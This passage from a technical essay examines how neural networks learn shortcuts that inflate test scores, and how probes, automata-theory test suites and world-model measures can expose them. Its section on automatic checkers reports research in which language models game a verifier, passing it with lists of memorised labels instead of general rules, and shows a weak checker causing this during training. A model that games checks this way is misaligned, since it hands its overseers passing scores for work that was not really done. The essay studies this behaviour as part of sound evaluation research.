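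where $A_{\text{out}}$ is its accuracy on items where the shortcut and the target rule agree, and $A_{\text{in}}$ is its accuracy on items in $D$. A network that follows only the shortcut gets everything right outside $D$ and everything wrong inside it. If $D$ holds 5% of the test items, that network scores $0.95 \cdot 1 + 0.05 \cdot 0 = 95\%$. Very different networks get the same total:

| Network | Outside $D$ | Inside $D$ | Total |
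|---|---|---|---|
| Follows only the shortcut | 100% | 0% | 95% |
| Follows the target rule but slips at random | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Errs only where the rules agree | 94.7% | 100% | 95% |

A higher total score $A$ raises the minimum possible score inside $D$, because $A_{\text{in}}$ must be at least $1 - (1-A)/e$. If $e$ is 5%, a total of 99% implies at least 80% inside $D$. But a designer can only do this calculation for a shortcut they already know about.

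The shortcut for the sum of three terms modulo 127 can't predict the fourth term. A sequence of 23 terms has 20 predictions, so a network that knows only the shortcut would still average just over 95%. Chen and colleagues usually average accuracy over all positions, but for recurrences with three terms they also plotted each position separately. The plots showed that some networks had learned a shortcut and struggled with the first predictions. During training, low error at the many later positions had hidden the errors at the early ones.

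### Ability

A score of 95% is good evidence that the network will correctly answer about 95% of new items from the same generator. It is weaker evidence of the ability the task is meant to test, because that ability should carry over to other inputs. If half the items in a new data set belong to $D$, the same shortcut scores 50%.

*Ceiling of a Task* describes how to account for all shallow alternatives at once when the ability being tested is step-by-step computation. The *ceiling* is the best accuracy that any circuit of fixed depth and polynomial size can reach on a task with a given input distribution. Only accuracy above the ceiling is evidence of step-by-step computation. The ceiling is 100% for parity but, if TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, only one in 60 for even shuffles of five cards, which is the same as guessing.

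The highest score a shortcut can reach depends on the input distribution as well as the rule. Suppose we add a reset symbol to the five-card task that puts the cards back in their original order, and the generator picks it half the time. Strings without a reset are as hard as before. But a network that reads only the last 20 symbols goes wrong only if none of them is a reset, which happens in about one string in a million. So even if a task is proven to require many sequential steps, a high score does not show that the network performed them.

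The ceiling is hard to apply to a particular network because it describes what happens as strings grow without limit. It is also unknown for most tasks, including the mathematics benchmarks in *Ceiling of a Task*.

### Difficulty and learning time

Designers often measure difficulty by a setting of the generator, such as the length of a chain or the number of terms in a sum, but this can be badly misleading when a shortcut exists. For example, computing $x^n$ modulo 127 by repeated multiplication takes $n-1$ steps. But $x^{126}$ is 1 for every nonzero $x$, so only the remainder of $n$ after division by 126 matters. The millionth power therefore equals the 64th, which is $x^{63} \cdot x$. Since the square of $x^{63}$ is 1, $x^{63}$ is either 1 or −1. The answer is then always $x$ or $-x$, so a network that simply repeats $x$ is right about half the time on a problem that would take 999,999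 steps by repeated multiplication.

*LongReasonArena* (2025), a benchmark for language models, estimates the number of reasoning steps by counting the lines a reference program executes, but acknowledges that a model may use a different strategy. Chen and colleagues' work on recurrences shows how much the strategy can matter. Among the rules they tried that use four earlier terms, the networks generalised in cases where a two-term shortcut exists and had much more difficulty with the others.

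Among three-term rules with a shortcut, what the networks learned depended on the *delay*, the number of early predictions for which the shortcut isn't yet available. With a delay of one or three, the networks readily learned the shortcut and struggled with the original rule. With a delay of five or seven, they learned the shortcut first and the original rule later. With a delay of nine or 13, they learned the original rule directly.

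Learning times have the same problem. Researchers usually record the step at which accuracy first passes a threshold. If the threshold is below $1-e$, the shortcut alone can pass it, so the recorded time is for whichever rule the network learns first. For this reason, Dong's estimate, which the preprint later withdrew, compared the learning times of two different rules.

A network that uses only the shortcut cannot reach an accuracy threshold above $1-e$, but the time taken to reach that threshold may still not reflect the target's complexity, because the shortcut can affect how quickly a network learns the target. When Chen and colleagues gave errors on the first prediction 40 times their usual weight, the networks skipped the shortcut phase but took longer to generalise at later positions, where the shortcut would have helped. Learning time still measures how much training a network needs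 to reach a given accuracy on given data.

### Comparing architectures on the Long Range Arena

The Long Range Arena, a benchmark from 2021, tests whether networks can connect distant parts of sequences with 1,000 to 16,000 elements. Its tasks include judging film reviews byte by byte, deciding whether one paper cites another, and recognising small images, each presented as a single row of pixels. In *ListOps*, the network evaluates nested operations on digits, and in *Pathfinder* it decides whether a dashed line connects two points in an image.

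Transformers did poorly on the Long Range Arena. S4, a *state space model* (a recurrent design whose state changes linearly), raised the best average from 59% to 86%, and such results made state space models look better at long-range dependencies. But in *On the locality bias and results in the Long Range Arena*, Miralles-González, Huertas-Tato and colleagues (2025) came close to the best scores on some tasks with convolutional networks that can't connect distant elements. Each layer in these networks lets a position read only a fixed number of neighbours on either side. The table shows two of these networks alongside MEGA, the strongest model in their comparison.

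| Task | 2 neighbours per layer | 30 neighbours per layer | MEGA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 89.0% | 85.4% | 90.4% |
| Citations | 90.3% | 89.0% | 91.3% |
| Images | 46.6% | 83.6% | 90.4% |
| ListOps | 45.2% | 52.7% | 63.1% |
| Pathfinder | 51.8% | 72.3% | 96.0% |

On film reviews, the network with two neighbours has four layers, so it can link bytes at most eight places apart. That is enough to recognise a word such as "awful", and most reviews apparently require little more.

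On Pathfinder, by contrast, where guessing gives 50%, the network with two neighbours has learned almost nothing, and the one with 30 gets less than half of MEGA's advantage over guessing. Miralles-González and colleagues describe their results as fairly close to the best in general, which is too generous for this task, though they do single out Pathfinder as the task least dependent on nearby information.

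A model can also gain points on ListOps by guessing common answers. The operations are minimum, maximum, median and sum modulo 10, and the first three make some answers much more common than others. For example, the minimum of five random digits is 0 about 41% of the time. Always answering 0 scores around 17%. Looking only at the outermost operation and answering 0 for a minimum, 9 for a maximum and 4 for a median scores around 36%. The early transformer variants scored between 17% and 36%, so the differences between them may only reflect whether a variant had learned to read the outermost operation. Even a transformer that reached 63% was still guessing when the outermost operation was a sum.

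Much of the gap between architectures came from the training procedure. The order of the inputs doesn't affect the result of any of the four ListOps operations, so Miralles-González and colleagues could shuffle the inputs to create extra training examples. With this and similar techniques for the other tasks, a transformer averaged 85.7% on the five tasks in the table, up from 54.4% and close to MEGA's 86.3%. Amos, Berant and Gupta also closed most of the gap, by first training the networks to restore corrupted versions of the task's own data. They conclude that training from random parameters greatly exaggerates the differences between architectures. The original scores still show that state space models can learn these tasks with less reliance on such training techniques.

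*Viewing Transformers Through the Lens of Long Convolutions Layers* (2024) found that adding a preference for nearby elements can raise a transformer's score even on a test of distant connections. Rankings also depend on the choice of tasks. *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) compared eleven transformer variants, and the one with the best overall score didn't come first on any single task.

Researchers still draw conclusions from the benchmark. *Block-Biased Mamba for Long-Range Sequence Processing* (2025) treats its scores as a sign of better long-range processing. *WaveSSM* (2026) beat S4 on ListOps, reviews, citations and images, the four tasks where short-range networks do relatively well. But some versions of the model failed on Pathfinder, and all failed on the larger Pathfinder task. The paper acknowledges that the model's strong bias toward local patterns may make it worse at capturing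 very long-range connections.

A ranking based on local items could reverse on other data. *Revealing and Mitigating the Local Pattern Shortcuts of Mamba* (You, Tang and colleagues, 2025) reports that Mamba, a newer state space model, does well when the key information is in one place but has trouble when it is spread out. Even a ranking that holds up may not show which computation each network performs, as with BERT and ALBERT on the LEGO tasks.

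Similar doubts apply to graph neural networks. *On Measuring Long-Range Interactions in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) points out that rewiring the graph is enough to turn many synthetic long-range tasks into short-range ones. *Reachability is not enough* (2026) notes that, on natural data, overall error can be low even when distant information is completely absent.

### Internal mechanisms

Examining a network's activations has the same problem if the researcher uses the same inputs. Researchers often do this with a *probe*, a simple classifier trained to predict some quantity from the activations. Suppose a network stores only the shortcut's answer, and a researcher trains a probe to predict the target's answer. Because the two answers match on 95% of inputs, the probe can reach 95% accuracy even though the network never computes the target.

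Removing a component has a similar limitation. If accuracy collapses, the network needs that component for these inputs, but the component may belong to either rule. The researcher has to repeat the experiment on $D$ to find out which.

A mechanism can also be correct for one part of the answer and useless for the rest. The last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two factors, so a network can get the final 2 of $1234 \times 5678 = 7{,}006{,}652$ from the 4 and the 8. Someone who traced that computation would have found a real mechanism, but not the multiplication algorithm. Deng et al. (2026), in *Language Models Are Symbolic Learners in Arithmetic*, conclude that language models never learn that algorithm, but first learn shortcuts that use few tokens and then add more complex patterns as training progresses.

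### Answers that pass an automatic check

Developers now train many language models by reinforcement learning on generated puzzles, where a program checks each answer to determine the model's reward. *RLVE* (2025) describes such a training environment as a text template, a problem generator and a checker. For a Sudoku, the checker tests whether the grid obeys all the constraints, so any grid that passes is a solution. When the model has to find a general rule, however, a checker can only try the rule on particular cases, so a rule that passes may still be wrong.

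Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, studied puzzles about trains. In a simple example, train 0 has a red car and goes east, and train 1 has a blue car and goes west. The model must give a logical rule for which trains go east, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". It can instead output a list that says train 0 goes east and train 1 goes west. A checker that tests the output on the same two trains accepts both the rule and the list. The list fails on any other eastbound train, but the test includes no such trains, so here $D$ has no weight in the score.

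Helff and colleagues detected such lists by renaming all the trains and cars and checking the same output again. The rule about red cars still works, but the list uses names that no longer exist. The table shows results for the 250 hardest puzzles. The last column, the sum of the other two, is the score the ordinary checker would have given.

| Model | Passes with new names | Passes only with the old names | Ordinary score |
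|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 0.4% | 50% |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 44% | 24% | 68% |
| GPT-5 nano | 3% | 74% | 77% |

The ordinary checker would have ranked these three models in the reverse of the correct order. Some lists were also harder to spot. GPT-5 once wrote what looked like a general rule, "a train goes east if it has this car, or that car", but it named a specific car for each train.

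A training experiment shows that a weak checker can cause this behaviour. Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a seven-billion-parameter model, one with the ordinary checker and one with the renaming checker. With the ordinary checker, the rewards under the two checks began to diverge after about 250 steps and differed by about 3.5 points out of 10 after 500 steps. With the renaming checker, the gap stayed near zero.

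The evidence from finished models is less clear. None of the models without this kind of training produced lists, but neither did Olmo 3, which had it. Olmo 3.1, which had more of it, produced 13 lists in 1,000 puzzles. Helff and colleagues also had to assume how OpenAI trained its models. GPT-5 mini produced more lists when it reasoned longer, but its share of genuine solutions on the hardest puzzles also rose, from 8% at low effort to 44% at high.

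Training on puzzles can still build skills that transfer. *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) trained a model only on constraint puzzles, first with worked examples and then with reinforcement learning. The share of hard mathematics problems it solved at least once in 32 attempts rose from 16% to 36%. Memorising labels could not have produced that gain. Generators can also remove some surface cues. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) uses new names in every logic problem and shuffles the order of the statements, but the logic itself may still allow shortcuts.

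### Simpler rules in ARC puzzles

People also settle for rules that are too simple. In *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, the researchers collected wrong answers to ARC puzzles from 1,387 people. For each answer, a language model changed a few lines of a correct program until the program produced the same wrong grid. On the puzzles with human-written reference programs, the altered programs were 19.1% shorter than the originals on average. The procedure can shorten programs but never lengthen them, so the researchers also ran it on correct answers, and those programs became only 5.2% shorter.

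In one puzzle, people must colour the least common shape red and the others blue. A frequent wrong answer coloured the rightmost shape red, which fits the first two examples but not the third. About 21% of the wrong answers that the method could reproduce came from rules like this one, which fit only some of the examples. Another 1.7% came from rules that fit every example and differed from the intended rule only on the test grid. The study describes these rules as "arguably equally valid", but answers based on them still count as failures of reasoning in the puzzle's score.

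Language models showed the same tendency. Rules that fit every example explained 3.0% of reproducible errors for GPT-OSS-120B at low effort and 6.7% for Qwen3.5-27B, which solved far more puzzles. A stronger solver's errors may therefore be better evidence of gaps in the examples than a weaker solver's.

The study does not show how often people solve a puzzle with a rule that is too simple, because it examined only wrong answers. The method also reproduced only about half of those answers, and it probably missed rules more complicated than the intended one. So the human score on ARC could include some correct answers that came from rules that would fail on a different test grid, but nobody has measured how many.

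### When a cheaper rule is good enough

A rule that is always correct and takes less computation than the original is a legitimate solution, and often a better one. The MIT article *The unique, mathematical shortcuts language models use to predict dynamic scenarios* presents the methods that Li and colleagues found for tracking shuffles as clever mathematics. Chen and colleagues' networks needed alternative formulas when the experimenters hid some of the terms. If each term is the sum of the two before it and $q_8$ is hidden, a network can still compute $q_9 = 2q_7 + q_6$ without first recovering $q_8$. Marking the network down for not following the original rule would be strange.

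A rule that is sometimes wrong can also be good enough if the network will only receive inputs like those in the test and a 5% error rate is acceptable. However, a shortcut's errors always fall on the same inputs, which makes them harder to correct. If three networks each err independently on 5% of items, a majority vote between them is wrong only 0.7% of the time, but if all three follow the same shortcut, the vote is still wrong 5% of the time.

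The objection to shortcuts applies to claims about inputs that belong to $D$ more often than the test items did. It also applies to claims about the computation itself, such as how many steps a network takes or how hard the target rule is to learn. For a shallow equivalent, such as comparing the two end letters in the even pairs task, the objection applies only to claims about the computation.

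## Testing which rule a network has learned

When researchers suspect a particular shortcut, a discriminating probe is the most direct way to find out which rule a network has learned, and building one is mostly algebra.

### A probe for a small task

A generator shuffles the digits 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. It shows the network the first four digits, then their total modulo 5, then the last digit. The network must output the total of the last four of the five digits, also modulo 5. If the digits are 3, 1, 4, 0, 2, the network reads 3, 1, 4, 0, then 3 (their total, 8, modulo 5), then 2. The correct answer is 2, because 1 + 4 + 0 + 2 = 7, which is 2 modulo 5.

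Start by writing the target and anything else the network sees as equations, all modulo 5:

$$y = d_2 + d_3 + d_4 + d_5, \qquad a = d_1 + d_2 + d_3 + d_4.$$

Then look for identities in three places:

- *Nearby positions.* The two totals share three terms, and subtracting one from the other gives $y = a - d_1 + d_5$. This "update rule" reads three tokens instead of four.
- *Reordering.* The order of the last four digits doesn't matter, so a rule that only counts how often each digit occurs gives the target's answer on every input. That is full agreement, and a probe can't test it.
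- *Limits of the training inputs.* The five shuffled digits always add up to 10, which is 0 modulo 5, so $y = -d_1$. This "first-digit rule" reads one token.

Subtracting the target from each shortcut's output shows where the shortcut fails. The update rule is off by $e$, the error in the displayed total, and the first-digit rule is off by $-S$, where $S$ is the sum of all five digits. So the update rule fails exactly when the displayed total is wrong, and the first-digit rule fails exactly when the digits don't add up to a multiple of 5, neither of which occurs in the training data.

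| First four digits | Total shown | Last digit | Target | Update rule | First-digit rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 1, 4, 0 (training) | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3, 1, 4, 1 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 3, 1, 4, 0 | 4 (wrong) | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 3, 1, 4, 1 | 0 (wrong) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 2 |

Only the last item separates all three rules at once. If the five digits and the total can each take any of the five values, there are $5^6 = 15{,}625$ inputs, and 7,500 of them separate all three rules. A tester could run all 7,500 here, but would draw a random sample in a larger task.

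For each item, the tester records whether the network's answer matches the target, the update rule, the first-digit rule or none of them. A network that guesses will match each rule 20% of the time. The number of items needed to rule out guessing depends on how consistently the network follows a rule. The next table gives this number for a network that guesses whenever it doesn't follow the rule, with a 1% risk of mistaking a guesser for a rule-follower and a 1% risk of the opposite mistake.

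| Items on which the network follows the rule | Expected match | Items needed |
|---|---|---|
| all | 100% | 3 |
| half | 60% | 30 |
| a quarter | 40% | about 120 |
| a tenth | 28% | about 650 |

The network's accuracy against the target and its agreement with the shortcut's answers should be reported separately. Low accuracy could mean that the network uses the shortcut or that the probe confused it, and only the agreement score can distinguish the two. Dong gives accuracy only against the true sum, so it is unclear how many of the wrong answers matched the shortcut's.

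### When a probe misleads

No training sequence repeats a digit, so a network that adds correctly might still fail on sequences that do. A control for this is an item with a repeated digit on which all the rules agree. For example, every rule gives 2 for the sequence 3, 1, 4, 1 with total 4 and last digit 1. There are 505 such items. If the network fails on them too, its failure on the probe is only weak evidence that it learned a shortcut. Wrong totals have no equivalent control, because the target and the update rule disagree whenever the total is wrong. For those items, one can only check whether the network's answers match either rule.

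A network can also mix rules. If half its answers match the target and half match the update rule, it may be switching between them depending on the digits. Breaking the scores down by input can show whether it is. Each training run also needs its own scores, because averaging one run that adds with one that updates would give the same even split.

A larger problem is that a probe rules out only the alternatives it was built to test. In this task, the last four digits in training are always 0 to 4 with one digit missing. A network could find the missing digit $m$ and answer $-m$, without adding anything. On the item 1, 1, 4, 0, total 1, last digit 2, the first-digit rule gives 4 and the target rule gives 2. The missing digit is 3, and $-3$ is also 2 modulo 5. A probe made of items like this would catch the first-digit rule, but a network using the missing-digit rule would get a perfect score.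 To expose that rule, the probe's designer would have to think of including items with a repeat among the last four digits.

### Changing the inputs without a suspect

Testers who have no particular shortcut in mind often use longer sequences. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026) trains GPT-2 models on finite-state tasks with strings of up to 50 symbols, then tests them on length ranges up to 451–500, with 1,000 strings in each. A model succeeds if its accuracy stays close to the original beyond twice the training length. For each task, the researchers tried up to 1,000 random starting points until five runs scored 100% at the training lengths. Success in this setup shows what a model can learn, which may be quite different from what it learns in a typical run.

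Length tests can miss a shortcut or wrongly suggest one. A shortcut that holds at every length passes, as would the rule $2s_{t-1} - s_{t-K-1}$ for running sums if every position is enabled. A network that has learned the right procedure can still fail, because transformers also have trouble with copying arbitrary strings and retrieving a symbol by its position on long inputs, as Kraus and colleagues found.

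Changing how often each symbol occurs has exposed incomplete lookup tables for parity, but whether this test works also depends on the shortcut. In the digit task, drawing the five digits independently makes the first-digit rule wrong 80% of the time. This change would never expose the update rule, because the displayed total would still be correct.

A stricter test uses pairs of nearly identical strings that have different answers. In *MLRegTest*, van der Poel, Lambert and colleagues (2023) built training and test sets for 1,800 regular languages (sets of strings that a finite-state machine can recognise). Half of the test sets contain random strings, and the rest contain pairs of strings that differ by a single edit, only one of which belongs to the language. The networks generally did worse on these pairs, and van der Poel and colleagues conclude that random test data can mislead researchers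 into thinking a network has generalised correctly.

Pairs of strings that differ by one edit but have opposite answers are hard for a rule based on a rough property of the whole string, because one edit barely changes that property. These pairs add little when testing parity, where every string has a neighbour with the opposite answer, so a random test already contains only borderline cases.

Another option is to compare training runs. If two runs have the same loss but give different answers to a new input, at least one of them is wrong on it. Inputs where the answers differ are a good place to look for an algebraic identity. This method finds nothing if all the runs have learned the same shortcut.

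### Predicting the errors

A researcher who thinks they know a network's rule can use it to predict where the network will fail. Zhang, Tigges and colleagues (2023), in *Can Transformers Learn to Solve Problems Recursively?*, did this with small transformers that add one to a binary number. The target rule works from the right, turning 1s into 0s until it reaches a 0, which it turns into a 1, so 1011 becomes 1100.

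To find the learned rule, the researchers interfered with a network while it was writing its answer. When they changed digits it had already written, the network could still complete the rest correctly. When they changed its position information, it wrote a 1 followed by 0s in the wrong place. They concluded that the network finds where the final run of 1s begins, copies the digits up to the 0 before that run, changes that 0 to a 1, and fills the rest with 0s.

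This rule fails when the number consists entirely of 1s, because there is no 0 before the run and the answer needs an extra digit (111 becomes 1000). The network got every such number wrong. Only 17 of the numbers up to 131,072, the size of the largest training set, consist entirely of 1s, so the reconstructed rule is correct for 99.99% of the numbers in that range.

Zhang and colleagues say they can predict 91% of failures, but this figure covers only one function and one learning-rate setting. It is the share of failures in which the network wrote one 0 too few, such as 100 instead of 1000. The missing 0 is the best evidence for the reconstruction. A network that carried digit by digit and ran out of steps might also fail on numbers made only of 1s, since these require the longest carry for their length, but it would have less reason to stop exactly one 0 short.

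A rule reconstructed from one network may not apply to the next. When Zhang and colleagues reversed the order of the digits, the network learned a different rule, which was to start copying once it had written its first 1. Planting a 1 early made it copy the remaining digits correctly in about 93% of cases. The learning rate also seemed to change the algorithm. In a 2024 follow-up, *Transformer-Based Models Are Not Yet Perfect At Learning to Emulate Structural Recursion*, Zhang, Tigges and colleagues again attribute failures to shortcuts that miss edge cases rare in training.

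Error prediction needs errors to predict. It can't say anything about a network whose shortcut is always right.

### Test sets from automata theory

Engineers have a similar problem when they must check that a device follows its specification without opening it. If the specification is a finite-state machine, the *W-method* produces a finite list of test strings for a chosen $k$. A device that passes them all is correct on every string, provided it has at most $k$ more states than the specification. *Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata* (Kocsis, Koenders and colleagues, 2026) credits the method to Chow and Vasilevskii.

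The method needs a set $C$ of strings that together reach every state of the specification, and a set $W$ of endings that tell its states apart. Both include the empty string. The test strings are all combinations

$$C \cdot \Sigma^{\le k+1} \cdot W,$$

where the middle part stands for every string of up to $k+1$ symbols.

In an example from Kocsis and colleagues, the task is to decide whether the second-to-last letter in a string of a's and b's is an *a*. The machine has to remember the last two letters, which takes four states. The empty string, *a*, *aa* and *ab* each reach a different state. Two endings are enough to distinguish the states. The machine's answer with nothing added shows whether the second-to-last letter is an *a*, and its answer after adding one *a* shows whether the last letter was. With $k = 0$, there are 14 distinct test strings, none longer than four letters. They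 separate the target from every wrong rule that a machine with up to four states can carry out, including rules nobody has thought of.

*Small Test Suites for Active Automata Learning* (Kruger, Junges and Rot, 2024) sets out the proof in two steps. First, if the device gives the right answers on $C$ followed by $W$, it must have at least as many distinct states as the specification, and the strings in $C$ reach that many. Second, at most $k$ states are left, so $k$ further symbols are enough to reach them all. One more symbol tests every move out of every state, and the endings check where each move leads.

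The W-method's weak point is that the tester has to choose $k$ without being able to look inside the device. *Conformance Testing of Mealy Machines Under Input Restrictions* (2022) describes $k$ as a measure of the uncertainty about the device. No finite test set works against machines of every size, and the number of tests grows exponentially with $k$. For parity, the W-method needs $3 \cdot 2^{k+1} - 1$ strings, which is five for $k = 0$ but over six million for $k = 20$.

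Suppose a network counts 1s and gives the right parity for up to 74 of them but the wrong parity for 75 or more. As a finite-state machine it has 77 states, 75 more than the target. The test set guaranteed to expose every incorrect machine of that size contains about $2 \times 10^{23}$ strings. Somebody who suspects an incomplete table needs only one string, containing 75 1s.

Extra assumptions can shrink the test set. Kruger and colleagues use a toy coffee machine with four inputs, two of which do nothing in the hypothesis they are testing. Leaving those two out of the middle part reduces the test set from 112 strings to 12, at the risk of missing an error that involves them. Any small $k$ is hard to justify for neural networks. A recurrent network's state is a long vector, and a transformer can access the whole string, so either could behave like a machine with very many states.

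Another approach is to extract a machine from the network and compare it with the target. In *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017) used an algorithm that runs the network on chosen strings and proposes the smallest machine consistent with its outputs. They built a second machine by grouping similar state vectors. When the two machines disagreed on a string, they ran the network on it to find out whether the proposed machine was wrong or the grouping was too coarse, then corrected the error and continued.

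The method found strings that some of the researchers' networks misclassified, even though those networks had scored 100% in both training and testing. The researchers check each error against the network, so all the errors found are real. But even if the two machines end up identical, the network may behave differently from them on some string that neither comparison reached.

### Equivalent histories

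Two histories are equivalent if they leave the system in the same state. In parity, (1, 1) and (0, 0, 0) are equivalent, so the correct answers after both are the same whatever inputs follow. A network that tracks the state should therefore treat them alike.

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) proposed two measures for networks that predict which symbols may come next. *Compression* is tested on pairs of histories that lead to the same state. A pair counts as correct if the network accepts the same continuations after both histories. *Distinction* is tested on pairs that lead to different states, using the shortest continuations that are allowed after the first history but not the second. Distinction recall is the share of these continuations that the network also accepts after the first history and rejects after the second.

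A model can do well on a test of only the next symbol while having learned almost nothing about the underlying rules. Vafa and colleagues imagine a version of Connect 4 with seven columns, each 1,000 discs high, in which play continues until the board is full. A player can drop a disc into any column that isn't full. A model that ignores the board and picks a column at random makes a legal move in over 99% of positions, but its distinction recall is zero.

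Researchers trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan. One network was trained on shortest routes, another on shortest routes with random changes to the street lengths, and a third on random walks. The last column of the table shows how often a network still completed a valid route when each of its turns had a 10% chance of being replaced with the legal turn to which it gave the lowest probability.

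| Training routes | Next turn legal | Compression | Distinction recall | Valid routes with detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | nearly 100% | 10% | 20% | 6% |
| Shortest, altered lengths | nearly 100% | 5% | 24% | 4% |
| Random walks | nearly 100% | 50% | 100% | 100% |

The measures predict which networks can handle detours. They don't require guessing the learned rule, but they assume that the true system is a finite-state machine and that the tester has it. They also need a threshold, because a network gives every continuation some probability. Vafa and colleagues count a turn as accepted if the network gives it a probability above 1%. It is reasonable for a network trained on shortest routes to give a legal but pointless turn less than that, so some of its low score may reflect how people drive rather than a faulty map. This explanation doesn't apply to the network trained on random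 walks, which still treated only half of the equivalent histories alike.

*Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (Balogh and Jelasity, 2026) avoids the threshold by trying to force an error. The study trained 24 transformers on chess games and tested them against opponents that played only legal moves. The strongest opponent chose the move that made some illegal reply most likely. Networks trained on ten million random games made legal moves well over 99% of the time on ordinary test games, but this opponent got them to make an illegal move in at least 97% of games.

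A network trained on 16 million human games looked much sounder, with a failure rate of about 38%, but the rate rose to 86% when games began with 60 random moves. Many of the networks also became unreliable beyond 150 moves, the length of the longest games in the training data. An attack like this can prove that a network breaks the rules, but not that it follows them. Vafa and colleagues' detours, used as an attack, did about as well as random moves.

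The same idea works for tasks with a single correct answer. The parity network that fails from 75 ones onwards answers "even" after a history with 70 ones and after one with two. After ten more 1s, the counts are 80 and 12, and its answers differ, which exposes the error even if nobody suspected that the network uses a table. However, the test depends on sampling a history with 70 ones, which a generator of 100 fair bits almost never produces, and a shortcut that is always correct would pass it.

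### Evidence from inside the network

Reading information out of a network's activations isn't enough to separate rules that agree on every input. Balogh and Jelasity trained simple classifiers to recover the chess board from their networks' activations, and used one opponent that tried to make the recovered board as wrong as possible. For the networks trained on the three largest data sets with ordinary next-token prediction, only 14% to 19% of the illegal moves this opponent provoked would have been legal on the recovered board. In the other cases, the network played the illegal move even though its activations contained enough information to rule it out.

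Activation patching can test whether a transformer solves the even pairs task by counting differences between adjacent letters or by comparing the end letters. The tester takes the activations at a middle position from a string where that letter differs from the one before it, and puts them into a string where the two are the same. If the network counts and that position stores the result of the comparison, the count changes by one and the answer should flip. If the network compares the end letters, the answer should stay the same. The tester has to repeat this at every layer and at many positions, because an unchanged answer may only mean that the network stores the count somewhere else.

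For a recurrent network, the question of which rule it has learned may have no answer. To count changes, the network needs to remember the current letter and whether the number of changes so far is even. To compare the ends, it needs to remember the current letter and the first one. But the number of changes is even exactly when the current letter equals the first, so each pair of facts determines the other. Both rules therefore describe the same four states, and no experiment on those states can show that the network follows one rule rather than the other.

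## Building tasks without a cheap alternative

A probe tests only for shortcuts that somebody has already thought of. After finding shortcuts in three synthetic tasks, Dong recommends using tasks that provably have none and offers one based on parity.

### The query-parity task

The generator writes sequences of 96 tokens, most of them random bits that are equally likely to be 0 or 1. At intervals it inserts a query token, immediately followed by the answer. The answer is the parity of $K$ of the $W$ bits just before the query. Dong calls these $W$ bits the window. The $K$ relevant positions in the window stay the same throughout a training run, and the other $W-K$ positions hold distractors. The network has to learn which positions matter.

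Suppose the window has five places, and the first, third and fourth are relevant. If the window contains 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, the relevant bits add up to 3, so the answer is 1.

Queries are at least $W+3$ positions apart. With a window of $W=5$ positions, a query at position 20 has its answer at position 21, and the next query comes no earlier than position 28. If it comes at 28, its window covers positions 23 to 27, which include neither the earlier query nor its answer and share no bits with the earlier window.

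#### Why partial information is useless

Suppose a rule reads everything before the query except the bit in the fourth place. In the example, the other two relevant bits add up to 2, which is 0 modulo 2, so the answer equals the hidden bit. That bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and no other token gives any information about it because the generator draws each bit independently.

The same argument works for any $K$. The answer equals the hidden bit plus a known number, modulo 2, and adding a known number to a fair bit gives another fair bit. A rule that misses several relevant bits has even less information, so every rule that misses at least one is right exactly half the time.

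Training can't reward such a rule for being partly right, either. If the rule gives the answer 1 a probability of $p$, its expected loss is

$$-\tfrac12 \ln p - \tfrac12 \ln(1-p),$$

which is lowest at $p = \tfrac12$, where it equals $\ln 2 \approx 0.693$. That is the loss of a network that has learned nothing about the bits.

Earlier answers don't help a network compute the current one, because each answer depends only on fresh bits in its own separate window. If the windows overlapped, a network could sometimes update the previous answer, as with a sliding sum. A rule that uses every earlier answer and $K-1$ of the current relevant bits still scores 50%, so a network that reliably scores higher must be using all $K$.

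The proof depends on the bits being fair and independent. If each bit were 1 with probability 0.6, a rule that missed one relevant bit could be right 60% of the time. A poor choice of random number generator can also make the bits dependent. For example, the lowest binary digit of a full-period linear congruential generator with a power-of-two modulus alternates between 0 and 1, so if a designer used it for the bits, one bit would be enough to predict every answer.

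Dong extends the argument to sums modulo any number. Adding a known number to a uniformly random one leaves the result uniformly random. Multiplication lacks this property because a single 0 determines the product. This difference matters in other synthetic tasks.

#### What the proof leaves open

The proof excludes rules that read fewer relevant bits and rules that reuse earlier answers, but it does not show how the network computes the parity. The network might count the 1s and look up whether the total is odd, combine the bits in pairs, or store an answer for each possible window.

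The last method is feasible in a small task. A five-place window has only 32 possible contents, and all of them appear in training, so a test cannot include a new one. A network that memorised the 32 answers would get a perfect score. It would still read all $K$ bits, which is what Dong needs to measure how learning time depends on part count. But the score would not be evidence that the network had learned an algorithm that works on longer windows.

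### The price

Without partial rewards, learning is slow. Dong measures the number of training steps until accuracy first reaches 75%, and reports that one more relevant bit multiplies this number by at least 11. The preprint gives neither the values of $K$ nor the step counts behind this figure, and its other results suggest a smaller increase. In a larger experiment with the same task, going from two relevant bits to five multiplied the number of steps by about 13, or roughly 2.4 per bit.

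The small window is probably part of the reason. With five relevant bits in five places, there are no distractors, so the network has only one possible set of places to find. Among the slowest cases, one more bit to learn multiplied the waiting time by 2.1 with a window of five places and by 3.9 with six. With seven or more places, these cases did not finish within the training budget. The clean version of the task is therefore practical for these two-layer networks only when both the window and the number of relevant bits are very small.

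### An experiment with missing parts

The task made it possible to test whether the wait depends on the size of the whole computation or only on the part that the network has yet to learn. Dong first trained networks for 8,000 steps on queries whose answer never changed, which taught them to respond without using any bits. The networks then learned the parity of one bit, then two, and so on. Each of these stages ended 500 steps after accuracy had been at least 90% on three consecutive checks.

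Dong saved a copy after each stage and trained the copies on larger parities. In the main version, 30% of the queries still asked for the old parity, so that the networks would not lose it. The experiment covered 46 combinations of settings, with 8 to 16 runs each. These are the median waits when three bits were missing:

| Relevant bits | Already learned | Missing | Median wait (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
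| 3 | 0 | 3 | 4,550 |
| 4 | 1 | 3 | 6,225 |
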